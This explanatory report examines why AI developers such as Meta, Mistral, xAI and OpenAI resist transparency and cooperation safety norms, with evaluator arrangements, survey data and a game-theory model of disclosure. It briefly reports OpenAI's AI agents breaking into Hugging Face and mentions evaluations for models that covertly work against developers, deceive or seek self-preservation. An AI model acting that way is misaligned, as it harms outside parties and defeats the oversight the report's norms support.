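# Getting resistant researchers and organisations to adopt shared AI safety norms of transparency and cooperation

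## The norms and the organisations that decline them

A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Two norms dominate discussion of how companies should handle AI risks. Under the transparency norm, developers disclose how they build, test and safeguard AI systems, and what goes wrong. Under the cooperation norm, rival developers share safety findings, test each other's systems or act together on risk. Both norms apply most strongly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these companies endorse both norms in general terms, but companies and individual researchers follow them less consistently.

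### The Research Culture Principle

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), an early statement of both norms, came out of a conference at Asilomar in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The fourth of the 23 principles, Research Culture, calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. The fifth, Race Avoidance, adds that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The signatories include some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and nonprofits, has a tenet in almost the same words as the fourth principle, with "openness" in place of "transparency".

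Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, interviewed researchers and ethicists about the principle, and all of them agreed with it. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because a principle that names no duties is easy to accept. Their doubts were mostly about what would happen when someone tried to apply it. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, asked what such a culture would consist of and wanted a next step stated right after the principle.

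Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, expected the principle to work better in universities than in companies, because companies have a competitive advantage to protect. Susan Schneider of the University of Connecticut worried about organisations, including governments, that would not go along with it. She thought regulatory agencies "may be useful" for dealing with domestic resisters, but she still saw value in setting norms that others would feel they had to follow. People were already discussing legal compulsion as a fallback when the principle was a few months old.

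Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, pointed out that disapproval only works on people who care what the disapprovers think. He saw no single AI community whose opinion could matter in this way, only a mix of programmers, roboticists, engineers and data scientists. According to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, he had made the same complaint to Gizmodo about the whole Asilomar exercise, saying it was an attempt to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity".

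Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, was the most hopeful of Conn's interviewees. He argued that companies badly needed skilled AI researchers, so researchers could make demands about openness and choice of project just as they did about salary. He also thought that open publication by company laboratories was becoming a norm that put pressure on the more secretive ones to open up. Later evidence gives little support to this second prediction. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100 for 13 developers, down 17 points in a year. Some of that drop may have occurred because the researchers tightened several indicators and added companies they had not scored before, but the average was only four points above its 2023 level.

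### What the norms require now

Havens's missing next step has since arrived. A frontier developer that follows both norms in 2026 does roughly this:

- It publishes a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and it issues a system card (or model card) that reports each model's capabilities, tests and limits.
- It reports serious incidents, such as a system causing harm or slipping out of its developer's control.
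- It admits outside evaluators, including embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to internal systems, records or staff.
- It shares safety findings with rivals, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each tested the other's models.

Companies can follow these norms and still compete. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark argued that developers cooperate by taking proper precautions, and that they are more likely to take them if they trust their competitors to do the same. Someone who will comply if enough others do is called a conditional cooperator. There is also a technical reason to work together. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by VentureBeat on the 2025 cross-tests, said that no single team could explore every useful way of testing a model.

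Outside evaluation has the least settled terms of the four practices. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that disclosed confidential information only with the companies' approval.

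More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for considerably more in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026. They want no frontier developer to own or govern the evaluators, or to pay them according to their findings. Each company should embed several evaluating organisations and let them air their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They should be protected against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

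Less than two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. In it, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A company could keep that promise and still fall well short of the standards in the letter.

### Refusal, silence, symbolic adoption and withdrawal

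In June 2026, Meta was a holdout from a norm that most comparable organisations had accepted. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing the company to submit its models for a voluntary federal review that OpenAI, Google and others had already accepted. Drawing on Reuters, the Turkish newspaper Sabah described Meta in *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı* as the only large developer without such an agreement. Meta replied that it shared the government's aims and expected to sign soon.

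The pressure on Meta was a mild sanction. A sanction is any cost that others impose for breaking a norm, from criticism to expulsion or a fine. People use sanctions partly because of free riding, which means benefiting from others' compliance without complying oneself. If several companies' openness reassures customers and legislators about AI in general, a company that discloses nothing benefits too, while keeping its secrets. But a company may hold out for other reasons, such as thinking the norm is bad, or it may just be slow to adopt it.

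Open refusal is the easiest form of resistance to deal with, because the refuser gives a reason that others can test. Meta openly refused in 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral, the French developer, comes close to open refusal on safety frameworks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, urged Mistral to publish a full framework and said that its leaders play down frontier risk. Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose models customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. It also said that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. This argument is about which kind of openness matters, and it does not explain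 why an open-weight developer could not also publish a framework.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has no published safety framework and did not answer the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer either, while the other five companies did. Ignoring a survey is weak evidence of anything, particularly when, as Axios noted, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and chose several reviewers who share its worries. The missing framework is better evidence, though it does not show the motive. The reviewers thought DeepSeek's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the company for deferring to the government. A company that follows a regulator's lead may be little affected by the disapproval of foreign peers.

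Symbolic adoption means accepting a norm in public while leaving practice unchanged. The institute's reviewers described something like it at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. (xAI has since become SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, as Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit* explains.) The company has published a framework with danger thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model, so in effect the thresholds were not binding. Elsewhere they saw milder versions of the fault, in frameworks that lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. Symbolic adoption is the hardest kind of resistance to detect from outside, because the visible part of the norm is in place.

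When an organisation withdraws from an earlier promise, anyone can at least compare the old text with the new. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached specified danger levels, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Such conditions may be sincere, but a company that adds them is no longer promising to pause regardless of its rivals.

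### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Some organisations do not clearly accept or decline the norms, and OpenAI was the most closely watched example in late 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that his company would do so too, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot.

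The terms are narrower than the promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes them assessor by assessor. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently; if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its part as a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal tests for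 behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Critics focused on who may talk to whom. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to speak to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring the company in before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues more bluntly that an investigation is not independent if its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi added that none of the four assessments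 checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, an omission that seems more serious than the lack of Slack access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage in which OpenAI also presented the pilot as support for its commitments under the White House document. Much of the disagreement is about which commitment to judge the pilot against. The pilot plausibly complies with the White House document, which requires only some independent outside evaluator, but it is a retreat from Altman's September pledge.

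"Partial adoption together with partial withdrawal" is a closer description than "symbolic adoption", because practice has changed. Outsiders are working on site with unreleased models, and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, and this early follow-up will matter a good deal. Before Apollo joined the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the whole exercise "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

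### Researchers and their employers

The same pilot shows that people within a company can disagree about how open it should be. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, all objected publicly to the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors haggle with the company for small improvements in access. He recalled asking colleagues why the auditors had to haggle at all, given Altman's promise, and said nobody had a good answer. These accounts come from people in dispute with a former employer, but they describe an organisation holding back while some of its staff wanted it to go further.

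An organisation can also keep employees who favour transparency from speaking out. The Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, despite having a reasonable written whistleblowing policy.

An individual researcher might resist by withholding a result until the grant or publication is safe, which Conn noted is common even in universities, by leaving a paper's risks undiscussed, or by refusing to work with a rival's safety team. A good argument, a respected colleague or a journal's rules can change that person's behaviour. A company also faces pressure from investors, customers, competitors and regulators, and it can keep declining a norm after most of its researchers have accepted it. Avin hoped that researchers, being scarce, would bring their norms into the companies that need them.

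The means of influencing resistant researchers and organisations range from argument, through pressure from employees, publishers, the public and industry peers, to legal compulsion. The evidence on each follows in that order, after the resisters' reasons for declining the norms and the conditions under which adopting a norm benefits them.

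## Why researchers and companies resist

Researchers and companies that decline the transparency and cooperation norms mostly give one or more of six reasons. They may think the risk is small, fear losing ground to rivals or to China, or believe that some disclosure is harmful. They may also suspect that safety norms protect the biggest companies, fear lawsuits and bad press, or accept the aim but think the proposed norm is useless. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly used at least four of these reasons in August and September 2026. Persuading resisters depends on knowing their actual reason, because legal protection, for example, won't reassure someone who fears losing ground to China.

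### The risk is small or remote

People who take this view usually think that forecasts of catastrophe are based on little evidence. They argue that today's language models have no motives of their own, and that upward trends are no reason to expect that later models will. Many also think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as companies using AI unethically. Zuckerberg made a version of this case in an August 2026 essay. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he thinks the most common worries are overblown and compares AI with earlier inventions that people feared and then prospered from.

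For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk and how well they knew eight technical terms, four from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning.

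The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. People in the second cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted more caution.

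Most respondents were unfamiliar with the ideas behind safety researchers' worries. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.) Another 58% had never heard of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, or had only heard the name. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

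Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This may be partly right, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, knew the terms and were very worried, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

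Scepticism about catastrophic risks doesn't necessarily lead people to dismiss them. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that these risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated can still think that developers should test for them and publish the results.

Other surveys also show a divided field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a much larger survey from 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents put the chance lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues,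 2026) consulted 272 experts more recently, but about which AI risks deserve priority, so Field's survey remains the closer evidence on why people disagree. However, Field's respondents answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At the time, 35% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that share might be lower now.

Most heads of frontier developers cannot plausibly claim to doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. When their companies resist a safety norm, they must have another reason.

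### Losing ground to rivals or to China

A developer can accept that AI is risky and still resist shared safety norms because of competition. If leads are a matter of weeks, a developer that pauses for a safety review may fall behind one that does not, and the less careful developer then has more say over how the technology turns out. Zuckerberg applied this argument to countries, writing that a policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models raced ahead. He has warned about Chinese technology for years, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. President Trump said after hearing from technology executives in September that any slowdown could let China take the lead, according to TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump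 ile görüştü*.

This is an argument against delay, but following many of the norms causes little delay. A safety framework or a system card takes staff time, but a company can write one while it trains and tests the model. Review before release is more likely to hold up a model. In May 2026 the technology investor David Sacks told Trump he feared that even voluntary government testing would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow releases. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, adds that he also worried a later administration could easily make the testing mandatory. The second worry is harder to address, because nobody negotiating a voluntary arrangement can bind a future president.

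Meta's own conduct suggests that it can sometimes tolerate a delay. In September Zuckerberg wrote that the company had chosen to slow work on its Muse models without first asking its peers to do the same. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump* quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. His position is consistent if he objects only to delays that others impose. But then his objection is about who decides, and it depends less on the danger from China than it seemed to.

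Fear of an American rival is easier to address than fear of China, because American companies can make matching promises under one legal system. A developer whose real worry is American competitors should be willing to cooperate if they do too. Addressing fear of China requires either norms that don't slow developers down or an agreement that includes Chinese developers.

### Disclosure that does harm

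OpenAI set off the best-known argument about dangerous disclosure in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. The company published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the training data, the code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

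Many machine-learning researchers objected to withholding the model. Researchers in the field normally published openly, and outsiders could not properly check the results without the model. Some thought the fears were speculative and the announcement was a publicity stunt. Defenders replied that a field with no habit of considering misuse before publication had to start somewhere, and that little would be lost by practising on a fairly weak model.

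OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while it and outside partners looked for misuse. It published the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and released a copy using about $50,000 worth of computing.

The outcome did not settle the dispute, because the lack of visible misuse could mean either that the danger was always slight or that the staged release gave people time to prepare. The copy is better evidence, since it showed that withholding a model may delay others by only a few months. But GPT-2 is a poor precedent for keeping safety information such as test results secret, because OpenAI withheld the model while explaining its risks publicly.

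That distinction applies to much of the modern problem. A system card should not include working instructions for defeating a model's safeguards or the answers to a test about making pathogens, but the developer can still report that it ran the test, how the model scored against its threshold, and what it did next. Even strong advocates of openness accept some limits. Zuckerberg argued for open models by saying that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but Fortune (2025) reports that he also acknowledged on a 2024 podcast that opening a model might not be safe if capabilities changed significantly.

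A company may also want to protect trade secrets, since describing how it trains or monitors its models may help a rival copy its methods. METR's risk report shows that outsiders can examine such information without publishing it. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to redact a report, but not to withhold the full version from all outsiders.

### Safety norms as protection for incumbents

Safety work has fixed costs. A testing team, an outside audit and a board committee are minor expenses for a company with billions in revenue, but they could ruin a start-up. If the large companies also write the rules, they can choose requirements they already meet. On this view, a shared safety norm may greatly reduce competition while only slightly reducing risk.

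The argument was sharpest in 2026, over Hassabis's July proposal for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing such a body. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

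Officials put the FINRA-style plan to Trump and several AI companies in mid-August, and Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, citing Politico, gives two accounts of the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Another person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to reverse course, but urged him to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. If the second account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to shape the regulator rather than stop it.

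In September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to NDTV Profit, that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had each spoken to Trump against the plan. They mainly objected that it would give more power to the leading labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). The administration then dropped the proposal, although senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

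Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, made the same charge. Speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for such an exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Smaller labs also complained that summer that they were not allowed to read the government's AI rules, which made it hard to plan to meet them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping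 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. This removes half of what alarmed Ferguson, at least for OpenAI. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defended the body, arguing that frontier AI moves on a different timescale from ordinary federal rule-making.

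The standards body was never created, so nobody can say whether it would have entrenched the leading labs. Existing norms do not seem to have done so. Published safety frameworks and system cards were already common in August, when Ferguson himself called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he pointed to near-weekly releases and the apparently falling cost of building a competitive model. Mandatory review before release could be a much heavier burden, though, so the charge of entrenchment is stronger against the standards body than against transparency in general.

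### Lawsuits and bad press

A company that publishes an account of its own failure gives material to plaintiffs, regulators and journalists, and may look less safe than a company that kept quiet about a similar failure. A lawyer could reasonably advise silence even if everyone in the company believed in openness.

Companies face a real legal danger. The day after the White House accord was signed in September 2026, news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connected the investigation with scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. Late disclosure may therefore have been part of the trouble, which weakens the case for treating the investigation as a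 reason to keep quiet.

The evidence about bad press is more favourable to the resisters. Critics examined the terms of OpenAI's embedded-assessor pilot line by line, whereas a developer that lets no assessors in has no terms to criticise. The criticism was mostly fair, but other companies may conclude that it is safer to promise less. Critics who want other companies to follow OpenAI's example could reduce this effect by comparing each company with its peers as well as with its own promises.

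### A good aim and a useless norm

Some people who want AI to be safe may think a proposed norm is too weak to help. Critics of Hassabis's plan pointed out in Fortune (2026) that industry-funded regulators have at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA itself. FINRA also does little vetting of investment products before they reach the market, whereas the AI body was supposed to vet models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that the alternative under consideration had the same weakness.

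Others think the norm is unnecessary. Huang said that existing laws were enough to prevent the worst outcomes and that "we don't need new regulations". Zuckerberg similarly claimed that every lab already has the incentive to train safely. That is questionable because a developer bears only part of the damage when its system harms outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face.

The complaint that a norm is too weak has better support. xAI's thresholds are non-binding, for example, and Apollo Research has doubts about embedded evaluation. But few researchers seem to think safety work as a whole is futile. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time, and those in industry disagreed more strongly on average than the academics or even the safety researchers. Fewer than 20 respondents were from industry, so the ranking means little, but it shows no sign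 that engineers regard safety work as a nuisance.

### Stated reasons and operative ones

A stated reason for resisting a norm is a real one if the person or company would act differently without it. The practical test is to offer a version of the norm without the feature they object to. Someone who sincerely fears delay should accept disclosure that delays nothing, and someone who fears for trade secrets should accept a confidential review. Someone who wants to avoid the norm for another reason will reject the revised version too, or find a new objection.

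Musk does badly on this test. He opposed the standards body as a concentration of power, but according to TRT Haber he then proposed that the leading AI companies check each other's models before release. This would give those companies a formal role in their rivals' releases, with no independent body in between. The proposal may have other merits, but someone worried about the power of leading labs would not choose it.

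Zuckerberg's motives are harder to judge. He told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss, and Meta's return to releasing open models is consistent with that. But Meta had turned to a closed model before then, and Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reports that Meta's Muse Spark trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and that Meta sells it as a cheaper alternative. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* adds that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over both rivals. His principle and his company's interest currently favour the same policy, so neither his essay nor Meta's open releases can show which one motivates him.

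Zuckerberg's commitments are somewhat more informative. According to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the White House accord, which includes an outside auditor or evaluator, grew out of his own thinking at a state dinner the week before. He has also promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. So he is willing to accept some outside checking. However, the accord is voluntary, and agreeing to something that demands little is weak evidence of sincerity. A better test would be to offer Meta a binding duty to admit evaluators, with published rules, lighter requirements for small developers and no seat for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on the body that writes the rules. That offer would remove most of his objection if he really objects to centralisation.

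Gomez's position is easier to test because he objects to who writes the rules, which implies he would accept rules written openly by a wider group. The test also applies to the labs that promote safety norms. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want safety rather than protection from competitors, they should be willing to exempt small developers from the most expensive duties and let outsiders draft the standards.

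The test has limits, because an objector may refuse the revised norm for a second, equally sincere reason, and people within a company have different reasons. A self-serving objection can also be correct. Even if Meta opposed the standards body purely for commercial advantage, the body might still have favoured Meta's rivals. So it makes sense to fix the flaw an objector points out, whatever the motive, and then see whether the objector changes position.

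| Reason for resisting | Response that could answer it | What a sincere objector should accept |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is small or remote | Evidence from incidents and tests, explained to people outside safety research | Cheap disclosure that would show whether the risk is small |
| Rivals or China would gain | Matching commitments from rivals; norms that do not delay releases | Disclosure that costs no time, or a delay that rivals share |
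| Disclosure is dangerous or exposes secrets | Redaction and confidential review | Full access for outsiders bound to secrecy |
| The norm protects incumbents | Published rules, lighter duties for small developers, independent rule-writers | A binding norm that the leading labs do not control |
| Disclosure brings lawsuits and bad press | Legal protection for prompt reports; fairer comparison with silent companies | Confidential reporting of incidents |
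| The norm is useless | A stronger norm, or a trial with results | A trial with a measure of success agreed beforehand |

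## When adopting a norm pays: expectations, costs and thresholds

Several of the reasons for resisting a norm depend on what other companies do. A developer that fears falling behind its rivals might publish its safety tests if those rivals published theirs, and keep them secret otherwise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such a developer does better by adopting a norm and what would change the answer.

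### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to disclose their safety test results, without knowing what the other will do. A payoff sums up everything the company cares about, including profit, reputation and safety. These numbers are invented:

- If both disclose, each gets 4, because each learns from the other and the public trusts both.
- If both withhold, each gets 2.
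- If only one discloses, it gets 0, because it takes the bad press while its rival reads the results for free. The lone withholder gets 3.

Let p be the probability that one developer assigns to the other disclosing. If the first developer discloses, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4p. If it withholds, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Disclosing is at least as good as withholding when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least 2/3.

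This developer is a conditional cooperator even if it is entirely selfish. Two such developers can easily end up withholding even though both would do better if both disclosed. If each thinks the other is 60% likely to disclose, each expects 2.4 from disclosing and 2.6 from withholding, so both withhold and get 2 each instead of the 4 each would get if both disclosed.

Now suppose that a lone withholder gets 5, perhaps because it can use its rival's results to win a large contract. Withholding is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Disclosing is better only if 4p ≥ 2 + 3p, which would require p to be at least 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A developer would therefore withhold even if it were certain that its rival would disclose, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so more trust between the developers would not make disclosure the better choice.

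A penalty for withholding can make disclosing pay. Let p be the probability that the rival discloses. With an expected penalty of 1.5 (for example, a 50% chance of a fine of 3), withholding is worth 0.5 + 3p. Disclosing is worth 4p, so it pays when p is at least 1/2. More generally, an expected penalty of f lowers the threshold to 2 − f. If the expected penalty is below 1, the threshold is above 1 and disclosing never pays, since p cannot exceed 1. An expected penalty of 2 makes disclosing worthwhile whatever the rival does.

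The threshold also depends on when the penalty applies. Critics often single out a holdout but may say little when every company is silent. If the 1.5 penalty applies only to a lone withholder, withholding is worth 3.5p + 2(1 − p) and the threshold rises from 1/2 to 4/5, so this kind of disapproval is better at maintaining a norm than at starting one.

Attempts to spread a norm can change four quantities in this game:

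| Quantity | Example of an intervention | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about others | Evidence that a rival really does publish its results | Raises p, which is enough only if a lone withholder gets less than 4 |
| Cost of complying | A standard reporting template | Raises both payoffs from disclosing; when a lone withholder gets 3, a saving of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2 |
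| Gain from defecting | Customers who avoid companies that withhold results | Lowers the lone withholder's payoff; a cut from 5 to 3 creates a threshold of 2/3 where there was none |
| Penalty | A fine for withholding | Lowers both payoffs from withholding; when a lone withholder gets 5, a penalty of 1.5 creates a threshold of 1/2 |

### Five factors and four strategies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed AI companies with the same kind of game, using letters instead of numbers. In their version a company cooperates by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely:

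- High trust: each company is confident that the other will cooperate (p in the game above).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate (the payoff of 4).
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates alone (the payoff of 0).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the other's cooperation (the payoff of 3 or 5).
- Shared downside: both do badly if neither cooperates (the payoff of 2).

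The worse the outcome when both companies withhold information, the less a company risks by disclosing it. If a lone withholder gets 3 and the payoff when both withhold falls from 2 to 1, the threshold for disclosing drops from 2/3 to 1/2. So a company that comes to take AI risk more seriously may need less assurance that its rivals will disclose.

OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates the factors with examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that complied had little to fear from one that did not (low exposure). Manufacturers of USB connectors gain nothing by departing from the standard, because their product would not fit most devices (low advantage). Safety disclosure lacks this built-in enforcement, because a model with no published test results works just as well for the customer. Someone therefore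 has to deliberately create a disadvantage for developers that don't disclose.

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies. One is to promote accurate beliefs about the risks and the opportunities for cooperation. This works best if companies are too pessimistic about each other, or if they misperceive a norm, meaning that people privately accept a practice but wrongly think most others reject it. If rivals do intend to defect, accurate beliefs will lower p.

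Another strategy is for companies to collaborate on research, for example on countermeasures against misuse or on datasets for safety work. Joint projects can produce useful tools and show each company what the others are working on. The paper also recommends opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards or punishing low ones. The incentives could be social, economic, legal or specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

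Companies are reluctant to be open, but openness also helps them trust each other. Askell and colleagues suggest increasing it gradually. A company that reveals a little, then waits for its rival to do the same before revealing more, risks little at each step. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. The single-round game above therefore somewhat understates the chances of cooperation between companies that deal with each other for years.

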